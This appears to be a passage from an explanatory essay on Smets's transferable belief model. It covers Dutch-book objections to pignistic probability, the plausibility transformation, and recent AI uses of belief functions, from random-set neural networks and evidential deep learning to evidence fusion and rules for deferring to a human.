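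The disagreement is over whether Peter's innocence is evidence about the coin. He was certain to be innocent after heads and innocent with probability 1 − r after tails, so his innocence favours heads for every r above 0. Smets and Kennes answer with a variant in which the boss draws from a pack of cards, red for Mary and black for a man. They say that no black card has Paul's name on it, so it makes no sense to ask how many of them point to Paul. That is a good reason for not putting a number on r, but not for leaving Mary's probability at 1/2, because the direction of the change doesn't depend on the number.

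Smets's 2000 example of a broken circuit raises the same issue. Circuits from factory A are green, and those from factory B are white or pink. A sensor that detects only whether a circuit is pink reports that the broken one is not. Smets sees no reason for the agent to change its belief that the circuit came from A. But a report of pink would have proved that it came from B, so a report of not pink should count at least a little in favour of A, unless B's pink circuits never break. Smets accepts the Bayesian answer only if someone picked the circuit at random.

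Laskey, in *Belief in Belief Functions* (1987, online since 2013), found a case in which two different situations lead to the same belief function. A spy reports on whether the enemy will attack, using code 1 with probability 1/3 and code 2 with probability 2/3. The message is "banana", which means "I couldn't tell" in code 1 and "no attack" in code 2. The resulting belief function puts 2/3 on "no attack" and 1/3 on the whole frame. If code 1 is changed so that "banana" stands for both "no attack" and "I couldn't tell", the belief function stays the same, but a spy who saw that there would be no attack is now certain to send "banana", where before the chance was 2/3. A Bayesian therefore multiplies the prior odds of "no attack" against "couldn't tell" by 3 instead of 2. Laskey's defender of belief functions says that an agent without a probability for what the spy saw needn't respect what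 such a probability would imply. But "banana" is better evidence of "no attack" under the changed code, whatever the missing probability is.

### A sure loss

So far Smets can answer that his intuitions about evidence are different. The following bets do not rely on intuitions about evidence. Suppose the judge in the Jones case knows about Peter's arrangement beforehand, and so is sure to learn whether Peter did it. The judge trades at BetP throughout:

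| | Mary did it | Paul did it | Peter did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now: pays 2/3 for a ticket worth 1 on Mary, refunded if it was Peter | +1/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| Now: sells for 1/24 a ticket worth 1/6 on Peter | +1/24 | +1/24 | −1/8 |
| If Peter is cleared: sells for 1/2 a ticket worth 1 on Mary | −1/2 | +1/2 | no bet |
| Total | −1/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 |

Smets and Kennes endorse all of these prices. They state that a bet on Mary against Paul, called off if Peter did it, has odds of 2 to 1 before the alibi and even odds after it.

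The loss arises because the judge's price for Mary can fall but cannot rise. It is 1/2 now, and it will stay there if Peter is cleared and drop to 0 if he isn't. By the judge's own betting probabilities, the later price averages 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is 1/8 less than the present price.

Pricing the refundable ticket at 1/2 from the start, to match the later price, makes things worse, because the judge then loses without learning anything. The judge buys an ordinary ticket worth 1 on Mary for 1/2, buys a ticket worth 1/2 on Peter for 1/8, and sells the refundable ticket on Mary for 1/2. If Mary did it, the two tickets on her cancel, and the judge loses the 1/8 spent on the Peter ticket. If Paul did it, no ticket pays, and the judge again loses 1/8. If Peter did it, the judge refunds 1/2 and collects 1/2 on Peter, and still loses 1/8. This is an instance of a result that Hájek traces to Bruno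 de Finetti, which says that an agent must price a refundable bet on A given B at P(A and B)/P(B) or face a sure loss. Here that price is 0.5/0.75 = 2/3.

The judge can also lose without any refundable ticket, by buying the same two ordinary tickets and, if Peter is cleared, selling the Mary ticket back for 1/2. If the judge gives Peter some other probability q, the Peter ticket costs q/2, which is also the sure loss. The loss is zero only when q = 0, which is the case r = 0 again.

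To show that belief functions matter, Smets pointed to updates that differ from conditioning BetP. But those same updates allow a Dutch book when the agent knows in advance what it might learn.

### Smets's defence

Smets and Kennes discuss two kinds of Dutch book. The first uses two betting frames. In the power-plant example, the guard would pay 0.45 for a ticket on C1 and 0.60 for a ticket on "D2 or D3". If C1 and D1 turn out to be equivalent, the guard has paid 1.05 for a certain return of 1. Smets and Kennes reply that an agent who knows of the equivalence must choose one betting frame for both bets, and will then reject one of the bets. This reply works. An agent who doesn't know of the equivalence when it buys the tickets can still lose, but so can a Bayesian who has missed an equivalence.

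For bets made at different times, they distinguish two kinds of conditioning. In "hypothetical" conditioning, the bet is called off if A is false, and the agent conditions BetP in the ordinary way. In "factual" conditioning, the agent has learned A and applies Dempster's rule to its belief function before computing BetP. They argue that nobody can build a set of bets in which the same fact is unknown for some bets and accepted for others, since once a fact is known it is known for every bet. They also cite Frank Ramsey, who wrote in the 1920s that a conditional betting rate need not equal the degree of belief one would have after learning the condition, because learning it might alter one's whole system of beliefs.

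The distinction explains why the judge has two prices for tickets on Mary, but it doesn't stop the judge from trading at both, because the first tickets remain valid after Peter is cleared. The judge never treats the same fact as both known and unknown at the same moment. Ramsey's remark doesn't help much either, since he meant psychological effects, whereas Smets's agent follows a fixed rule.

Another possible defence is unavailable to an agent that has adopted Dempster's rule. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits Ian Hacking with pointing out in 1967 that an agent can move to any new probability function after learning something without exposing itself to a Dutch book. The argument for Bayesian updating therefore applies only to an agent that has settled in advance how it will respond to each thing it might learn, as an agent does by adopting Dempster's rule.

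The judge could also foresee the sure loss and refuse the first two bets, but by the judge's own calculation this gains nothing, because those bets are exactly fair at the opening prices. The expected loss comes from the later sale. With probability 3/4, the judge expects to sell for 1/2 a ticket that is by then worth 2/3, which is an expected loss of 1/8 with or without the other bets. To remove it, the judge would have to promise now to ask 2/3 for the Mary ticket if Peter is cleared, and so to bet as a Bayesian would.

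Smets returned to the question in a 1993 workshop paper, which he describes as solving the problem of dynamic decision making with belief functions. According to its title, nobody can build a Dutch book against the model, even though the model doesn't update by Bayes' rule. Without qualification, that claim is false for an agent that always trades at its current BetP. Snow (1998) took the opposite side in *The Vulnerability of the Transferable Belief Model to Dutch Books*, which appeared in the journal that had published Smets and Kennes's paper.

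A more radical defence denies that Dutch books matter. Hájek collects reasons for doubting that they do, including that an agent can refuse bets when it foresees a bookmaker's trap, and that exposure to financial loss may not show any fault in the agent's beliefs. Smets can hardly rely on these reasons, because he uses the threat of irrational betting to argue that decisions require a probability function. If sure loss is a good reason to make BetP additive, it is also a reason to worry about how BetP changes.

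### The plausibility transformation

One can avoid this Dutch book and keep Dempster's rule by replacing BetP. Cobb and Shenoy (2003), in *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models*, defend the plausibility transformation, which takes the plausibility of each single outcome and rescales these numbers to sum to 1:

Pl_P(x) = pl({x}) / (the sum of pl({y}) over all outcomes y)

Its main advantage is that it commutes with Dempster's rule. An outcome x lies in A ∩ B exactly when it lies in both A and B, so when an agent combines two mass functions, the plausibilities of x multiply:

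pl₁₂({x}) = pl₁({x}) × pl₂({x})

Bayes' rule also multiplies and rescales, so the agent gets the same probabilities whether it combines the evidence before converting it to probabilities or converts each piece first. Cobb and Shenoy credit this result to Voorbraak (1989).

In the Jones case Mary, Peter and Paul each have plausibility 0.5, so normalizing gives each a probability of 1/3. Clearing Peter then leaves Mary and Paul with 1/2 each, by Bayes' rule as well as by Dempster's. This removes the sure loss, but the agent now bets on Mary at 1/3 before Peter is cleared, even though a fair coin chose her with probability 1/2. Anyone who buys a ticket on Mary from this agent at that point gains 1/6 on average. Cobb and Shenoy respond that an agent using BetP is vulnerable too, if the boss always prefers Peter to Paul. But that agent loses because of a preference it couldn't know about, while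 the agent using normalized plausibilities loses because it ignores a chance it knows.

The plausibility transformation also depends on the frame. With only "a woman" and "a man" as outcomes, it gives Mary probability 1/2. Cobb and Shenoy show the same dependence in an example with two variables. Converting to probabilities and then summing out one variable gives a value of the other probability 0.625, while the reverse order gives 0.588.

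Their most striking example comes from Delmotte and Smets. Thirty sensors report whether a target is a friend or a foe. Eleven are good and work with probability 0.99, and nineteen are poor and work with probability 0.9. A working sensor is always right, and a broken one gives no information. Ten good sensors and one poor one report a friend, while one good sensor and eighteen poor ones report a foe.

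The agent favours "friend" by about 10 to 1 if it combines the evidence first, but "foe" by about 11 to 1 if it converts each reading to BetP and then multiplies. A net nine good readings favour "friend" and a net seventeen poor ones favour "foe". By Dempster's rule, a good reading multiplies the odds by 1/0.01 = 100 and a poor one by 1/0.1 = 10, so one good reading cancels exactly two poor ones, and nine cancel eighteen. After BetP the factors are 0.995/0.005 = 199 and 0.95/0.05 = 19, so one good reading cancels only about 1.8 poor ones, and nine cancel about sixteen.

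Cobb and Shenoy take the example to show that BetP is inconsistent with Dempster's rule, but it doesn't show that 10 to 1 for "friend" is right. A Bayesian who thinks a broken sensor is equally likely to show either answer gets the factors 199 and 19, and so favours "foe". To get 100 and 10, the Bayesian must assume that each sensor, if broken, was certain to show the answer it did, which resembles the assumption that the boss would never have picked Peter. Smets and Kennes object, in a similar example with a thermometer, that an instrument can break in so many ways that no probabilities for its behaviour are justified. This is fair, but an agent without such probabilities has little reason to trust a result that matches one of the most extreme choices for them. All but about 10⁻²⁰ of the combined mass lies on the empty set, so the agent should probably doubt the stated reliabilities before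 it believes either answer.

Smets (2002) offered a counterexample to the plausibility transformation with 70 hypotheses. It assigns mass 0.30 to h₁, 0.01 to h₂, and 0.69 to the set of all hypotheses from h₂ to h₇₀. BetP gives h₁ 0.30, h₂ 0.02 and each of the others 0.01. The plausibilities are 0.30 for h₁, 0.70 for h₂ and 0.69 for each of the others. After they are rescaled to sum to 1, h₁ has a probability below 0.01, and h₂ is more than twice as probable as h₁. An agent with 0.30 of direct support for h₁ would therefore sell a ticket that pays $1 if h₁ is true for less than one cent.

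Cobb and Shenoy accept this result. They argue that the 0.69 can move to any member of its set, and that BetP divides it by a random process that isn't part of the evidence. They add that if an agent combined 500 independent pieces of evidence like this one, almost all the mass would end up on h₂, as the plausibility transformation predicts, while multiplying 500 copies of BetP would favour h₁. But this doesn't tell the agent how to bet when it has only the first piece of evidence. An agent that combines the belief functions before computing BetP also prefers h₂ from the fourth piece of evidence on.

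Smets prescribes this order. His agent computes BetP only when it has to decide, so it never multiplies betting probabilities from separate pieces of evidence. Cobb and Shenoy find this unsatisfactory because agents alternate between learning and deciding, rather than learning everything before a single decision. Each decision affects what happens and what the agent learns next.

Alternation alone doesn't defeat Smets's rule, since an agent can compute BetP for today's decision and go on updating the original belief function. A problem arises when today's decision includes a plan for tomorrow. Suppose that before the judge hears about the alibi, someone offers to sell him a ticket that pays 1 if Mary is guilty. The price is 0.6, and he can buy it only if Peter is cleared. The judge plans to buy it, because conditioning today's BetP on Peter's being cleared gives Mary a probability of 2/3.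 When Peter is cleared, the judge recomputes BetP from the updated belief function, gets 1/2 for Mary, and turns the ticket down.

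## Use in AI systems that act under uncertainty

A robot or program can use Smets's two levels, one for holding beliefs and one for making decisions. It can distinguish having no evidence from having evidence that the odds are equal, detect conflict between the reports it combines, and wait to compute the pignistic probability, BetP, until it has to act.

Smets intended the transferable belief model for use in AI systems. In *Practical Uses of Belief Functions* (1999, online since 2013), he writes that the agent can be a piece of equipment, a computer program or a sensor. One of his examples is a classifier that Denœux invented in 1995 for training data with incomplete labels, where an expert may know only that a case belongs to class A or B. The program uses each training case as evidence about the new case. For a training case labelled {A, B}, it assigns some mass to {A, B}, more if the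 new case resembles it closely, and the rest to the whole frame. It then combines the evidence from all the training cases by Dempster's rule and picks the class with the highest pignistic probability.

Suppose one witness puts 0.8 on {A, B} and another puts 0.5 on {A, C}. The combined masses are 0.4 on {A}, 0.4 on {A, B}, 0.1 on {A, C} and 0.1 on the frame, so BetP is 0.68 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.08 for C. The program picks A, although neither witness assigned any mass to A alone.

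Smets made modest claims for such methods. He said that the probabilistic solution is often optimal if a statistician's assumptions about the missing data are close to the truth. He hoped that belief functions would do better when those assumptions are wrong, but admitted that in-depth comparisons were still lacking.

### Networks that output belief functions

A standard image classifier outputs one probability per class. In *Random-Set Neural Networks*, Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2023) train a network to output degrees of belief for sets of classes as well. The first difficulty is the number of sets, since n classes have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, which is 1,023 for 10 classes and about 10³⁰ for 100. They therefore keep only sets of classes that an existing network represents similarly: 20 sets for 10 classes, 200 for 100, and 3,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The single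 classes are always included.

In training, the target for a set is 1 if it contains the true class and 0 otherwise. For a picture of a cat, {cat} and {cat, dog} have target 1 and {dog} has target 0. The loss scores each output separately as a yes-or-no prediction (binary cross-entropy), with penalties for negative masses and for masses that sum to more than 1. To find the mass of a set, the program takes the set's belief and subtracts the masses of its smaller subsets. After training, the program sets any negative masses to zero and gives any unassigned mass to the set of all classes.

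Suppose the network has ten classes and outputs 0.5 for {cat}, 0.2 for {dog} and 0.9 for {cat, dog}, and the only other set with mass is the whole frame. The pair then has mass 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the whole frame has the remaining 0.1. BetP is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.61 for "cat" and 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.31 for "dog", so the network predicts "cat".

Manchingal and colleagues compared this network with a standard one, two ensemble methods and two Bayesian networks, all with the same underlying architecture. The closest rival was an ensemble of five networks. The last two rows of the table give scores for detecting unfamiliar images, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect:

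| | Random-set network | Ensemble of five | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.5% | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 71.6% | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy, ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 79.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Detecting house numbers among CIFAR-10 images | 94.9 | 93.8 | 93.1 |
| Detecting hard unfamiliar images among ImageNet images | 60.4 | 55.4 | 54.3 |

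These gains are real, but the comparison doesn't show that the belief function caused them. The random-set network has extra training targets that group similar classes, and it uses separate yes-or-no outputs instead of probabilities that must sum to 1. Either change alone might improve accuracy.

The loss also causes a problem. For each set, the output that minimises the expected loss is the probability that the true class is in the set. These probabilities are additive, so a perfectly trained network would put no mass on any set of two or more classes. Mass on larger sets therefore shows how far the network's outputs are from being additive, whereas Smets meant it to represent evidence that supports a set but none of its smaller subsets. It may still help to identify unfamiliar images. The gap between the upper and lower probability of the predicted class averaged 0.007 on CIFAR-10 images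 and 0.26 on house numbers, but on ImageNet it was 0.24 for familiar images and 0.27 for unfamiliar ones.

In *Random-Set Large Language Models*, Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) apply the method to language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Their example is the sentence "Joe likes to play ___". Probabilities of 0.5 each for "baseball" and "basketball" could reflect evidence that Joe likes both equally, or only that he plays one of the two. The belief functions for these cases differ, with mass 0.5 on each word in the first and all the mass on the pair in the second, but BetP is the same. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has too many subsets to list, so they add only 8,000 clusters of similar tokens to the single tokens.

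They fine-tuned three small language models from 2023 with and without this change. On 500 multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 89.6% for Llama 2, from 91.6% to 93.0% for Mistral and from 87.6% to 91.8% for Phi-2. The only baselines were the standard versions of the same models, so again the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the belief function. In a second test, they gave Llama 2 mismatched questions or answer choices to see whether its uncertainty would rise. On questions about a story, the gap between upper and lower probability rose from 0.13 to 0.28, but the standard model's entropy (a measure of how spread out its probabilities are) rose by a similar factor, from 0.39 to 0.90. On the science questions, the gap was close to zero with both matched and mismatched inputs.

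Both systems use Smets's pignistic formula without the transferable belief model. They don't combine evidence with Dempster's rule, and, like *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), they treat the belief function as a set of probability functions with BetP at its centre. *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses every non-empty set of classes by default and calls BetP a central estimate of the correct probabilities. Smets denied that there was a correct probability function behind the belief function.

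### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning, which needs less computation, has the network output evidence e ≥ 0 for each of K classes. Let S be K plus the total evidence. Each class gets mass e/S, and the remaining K/S, called the vacuity, goes to the whole frame. With three classes and evidence of 6, 1 and 0, S is 10, the masses are 0.6, 0.1 and 0, and the vacuity is 0.3. The network predicts with the probabilities (e + 1)/S, here 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. These equal BetP, which splits the vacuity of 0.3 equally among the three classes.

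Such a network needs only K + 1 masses for K classes, or 11 for ten classes. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), on predicting mental health conditions, applies the same restriction when it combines evidence by Dempster's rule. The restriction greatly reduces the number of masses, but the agent can no longer believe "Peter or Paul" without dividing that belief between them. Being able to leave such a belief undivided was a main reason for using belief functions.

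Critics doubt that the vacuity measures ignorance. The evidence numbers also define a distribution over class probabilities, which narrows as S grows. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), about how people click on search results, summarises proofs that the standard losses are lowest when this distribution shrinks to a single point. A perfectly trained network would then show no ignorance about the probabilities. The click model still uses the method, but as a heuristic that depends on rewarding spread-out predictions and stopping training early.

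Wang (2026), in *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, tested the vacuity directly. He trained small networks to predict the next character in *Moby-Dick* from the previous eight, and measured the evidence for each prediction by how often those eight characters occurred in the training text. Among predictions of equal confidence, the evidence total from standard evidential training had almost no correlation with this count (0.001). For a network trained on the counts for 80% of the strings, the correlation was 0.201 on the other 20%. This network also detected strings that never occurred in training, with a score of 77 where chance is 50.

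Even this network's vacuity did not help in deciding when to defer. Wang ranked its predictions from least to most uncertain and averaged the error rate as he accepted more of them. The average was 0.283 when he ranked by entropy and 0.515 when he ranked by vacuity. Since the network was wrong 52% of the time overall, ranking by vacuity was about as good as ranking at random. One reason is that a string can be common and still have several likely continuations. An agent that should defer when it is likely to be wrong needs to consider both how much evidence it has and how strongly that evidence favors one answer.

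### Combining evidence from several sources

Dempster's rule plays a larger part in systems that merge several reports. *Multi-Agent Framework for Audit Risk Assessment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses three programs to predict whether a company will have to restate its accounts. One reads management's discussion of the results, another looks at financial ratios, and the third reads the auditors' notes on difficult matters. Each reports a probability p of high risk. The system turns each p into masses, combines them by Dempster's rule and reports BetP. If the conflict between any two programs exceeds 0.3, the system refers the case to a human.

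On 640 company records from 2023, the system scored 78.2 at separating companies that restated their accounts from the rest, on the same scale, where chance is 50. The best rival scored 74.1. When the researchers replaced Dempster's rule with a simple average, the score fell to 75.8 and the average calibration error rose from 0.052 to 0.081, so part of the gain came from the combination rule. But only about 8% of companies in the whole dataset restated their accounts, so the test probably included about 50 of them. Averaging is also a weak baseline because, unlike a Bayesian update, it cannot become more confident when the sources agree.

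The way the system builds its masses is also questionable. It sets the mass on the whole frame equal to the entropy of p, so it treats a well-founded 50% as total ignorance, although belief functions were meant to distinguish the two. A calibrated estimate of 8.2% becomes 0.05 on high risk, 0.54 on low risk and 0.41 on the frame, which BetP converts to a 25% risk. The method also lowers the measured conflict between programs. If one gives 90% and another 10%, their conflict is only 0.23, and the system does not refer the case to a human.

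Berlenko and Krinkin (2026), in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, made a fairer comparison with Bayesian updating, using maps that robots build from laser readings, in which each cell is either occupied or free. They chose the masses so that BetP after a single reading equals the Bayesian probability. For example, if a reading gives a Bayesian probability of 0.88 that a cell is occupied, the matching masses are 0.76 on "occupied" and 0.24 on the frame. Any later difference comes from the combination rule. Belief functions produced boundaries 12% sharper than the Bayesian ones without this matching, but 22% less sharp with it.

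The Bayesian maps were better on every measure in all 15 runs of each simulation, though usually by little. With one robot, they classified 99.25% of cells correctly, against 99.12% for the belief-function maps. On real laser data from two buildings, their advantage was 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points. A route planner succeeded 99.8% of the time with either map. When Berlenko and Krinkin matched single readings by the plausibility transformation instead, Dempster's rule did slightly better on two measures and tied on the third. They did not test decisions that use the gap between belief and plausibility, where belief functions might be more useful.

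Several recent systems apply these ideas to language models. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) uses Dempster's rule to combine evidence from models that debate one another, and mentions similar work on conflicting retrieved documents and panels of AI judges. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) treats conflict among a model's internal features as a sign of hallucination, and converts beliefs to probabilities with the plausibility transformation. *A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems* (2025) is closer to Smets's model. It combines the beliefs of several classification rules with Dempster's rule and makes decisions with BetP, citing Smets's distinction between the credal and pignistic levels as the reason.

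Dempster's rule requires distinct evidence, and AI systems often break this condition. If N sources each put mass a on the same answer and the rest on the frame, the combined mass left on the frame is (1 − a)ᴺ. Ten copies of one language model that each support an answer to degree 0.3 leave 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03 there, so the combined belief in the answer is about 0.97. But the copies have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, so ten may be hardly better than one. The conflict mass does not reveal this problem, because copies that make the same mistake agree. A Bayesian who treats the copies as independent also becomes overconfident. *EviRank* (2026) raises a similar question about distinctness, because it fuses evidence from the meaning of the text, the model's attention and the model's output when a language model ranks items. Denœux's "cautious rule" is meant for evidence that is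 not distinct, but an agent must first recognise that it has such evidence.

### Deciding when to defer

Even with a good belief function, an agent that decides by BetP may fail to defer when it is ignorant. Suppose it must choose among three options. A right guess is worth 1, a wrong guess 0, and asking a human 0.2. Consider three states of belief:

| Masses | BetP of each option | Lower expected utility of a guess | Choice by BetP | Choice by lower expected utility |
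|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the whole set | 1/3 | 0 | guess | ask |
| 1/2 on the whole set, 1/6 on each option | 1/3 | 1/6 | guess | ask |
| 1/3 on each option | 1/3 | 1/3 | guess | guess |

Under pignistic probability (BetP), a guess is worth 1/3 in all three cases, so the agent never asks. Lower expected utility counts only the mass on the chosen option itself, because any larger set contains an option that would make the guess wrong. An agent that should defer when ignorant therefore needs a rule in addition to BetP.

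Lower expected utility may be too cautious, since in the first case the agent would ask even if asking were worth only 0.01. With a pessimism index of 0.9, which gives the best outcomes a weight of 0.1, a guess is worth 0.1 in the first case and about 0.22 in the second, so the agent asks only in the first. A designer could also keep BetP and have the agent ask whenever the mass on the whole frame exceeds a limit. The designer has to choose the index or the limit, because the belief function does not determine either.

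The choice of decision rule may not matter much on data similar to the training data. In *Making Set-Valued Predictions in Evidential Classification*, Ma and Denœux (2019) compared nine rules that let a classifier name several classes when it is unsure. On a standard three-class dataset, with fairly generous credit for naming two classes when one was right, the rules' average utilities were all between 0.902 and 0.919. They expected larger differences on data unlike the training data, such as data from badly calibrated sensors, where naming several classes should help most.

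A Bayesian agent can also distinguish ignorance from known equal odds, by holding a distribution over the chances of the three options. If it considers every combination of chances equally likely, each option has probability 1/3, and observing one outcome raises that option's probability to 1/2. If it has already seen each option 99 times, one more outcome raises the probability only to 0.336. Seeing one outcome before guessing is worth 1/6 in the first case and about 0.002 in the second, so the agent will give up more reward to learn when it is ignorant. But if it has to choose immediately between guessing and an option worth 0.2, it guesses in both cases, as an agent using BetP does.

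A Bayesian agent needs a prior, and a uniform prior depends on how someone lists the options, as the pignistic probability (BetP) does. In *Extend Transferable Belief Models with Probabilistic Priors*, Zhou and Feng combine the transferable belief model with a prior. Their agent has one mass function for its evidence and a second that also includes the prior, and it uses the second to bet. Its betting probabilities then need not depend on how the options are listed, but someone has to supply the prior.
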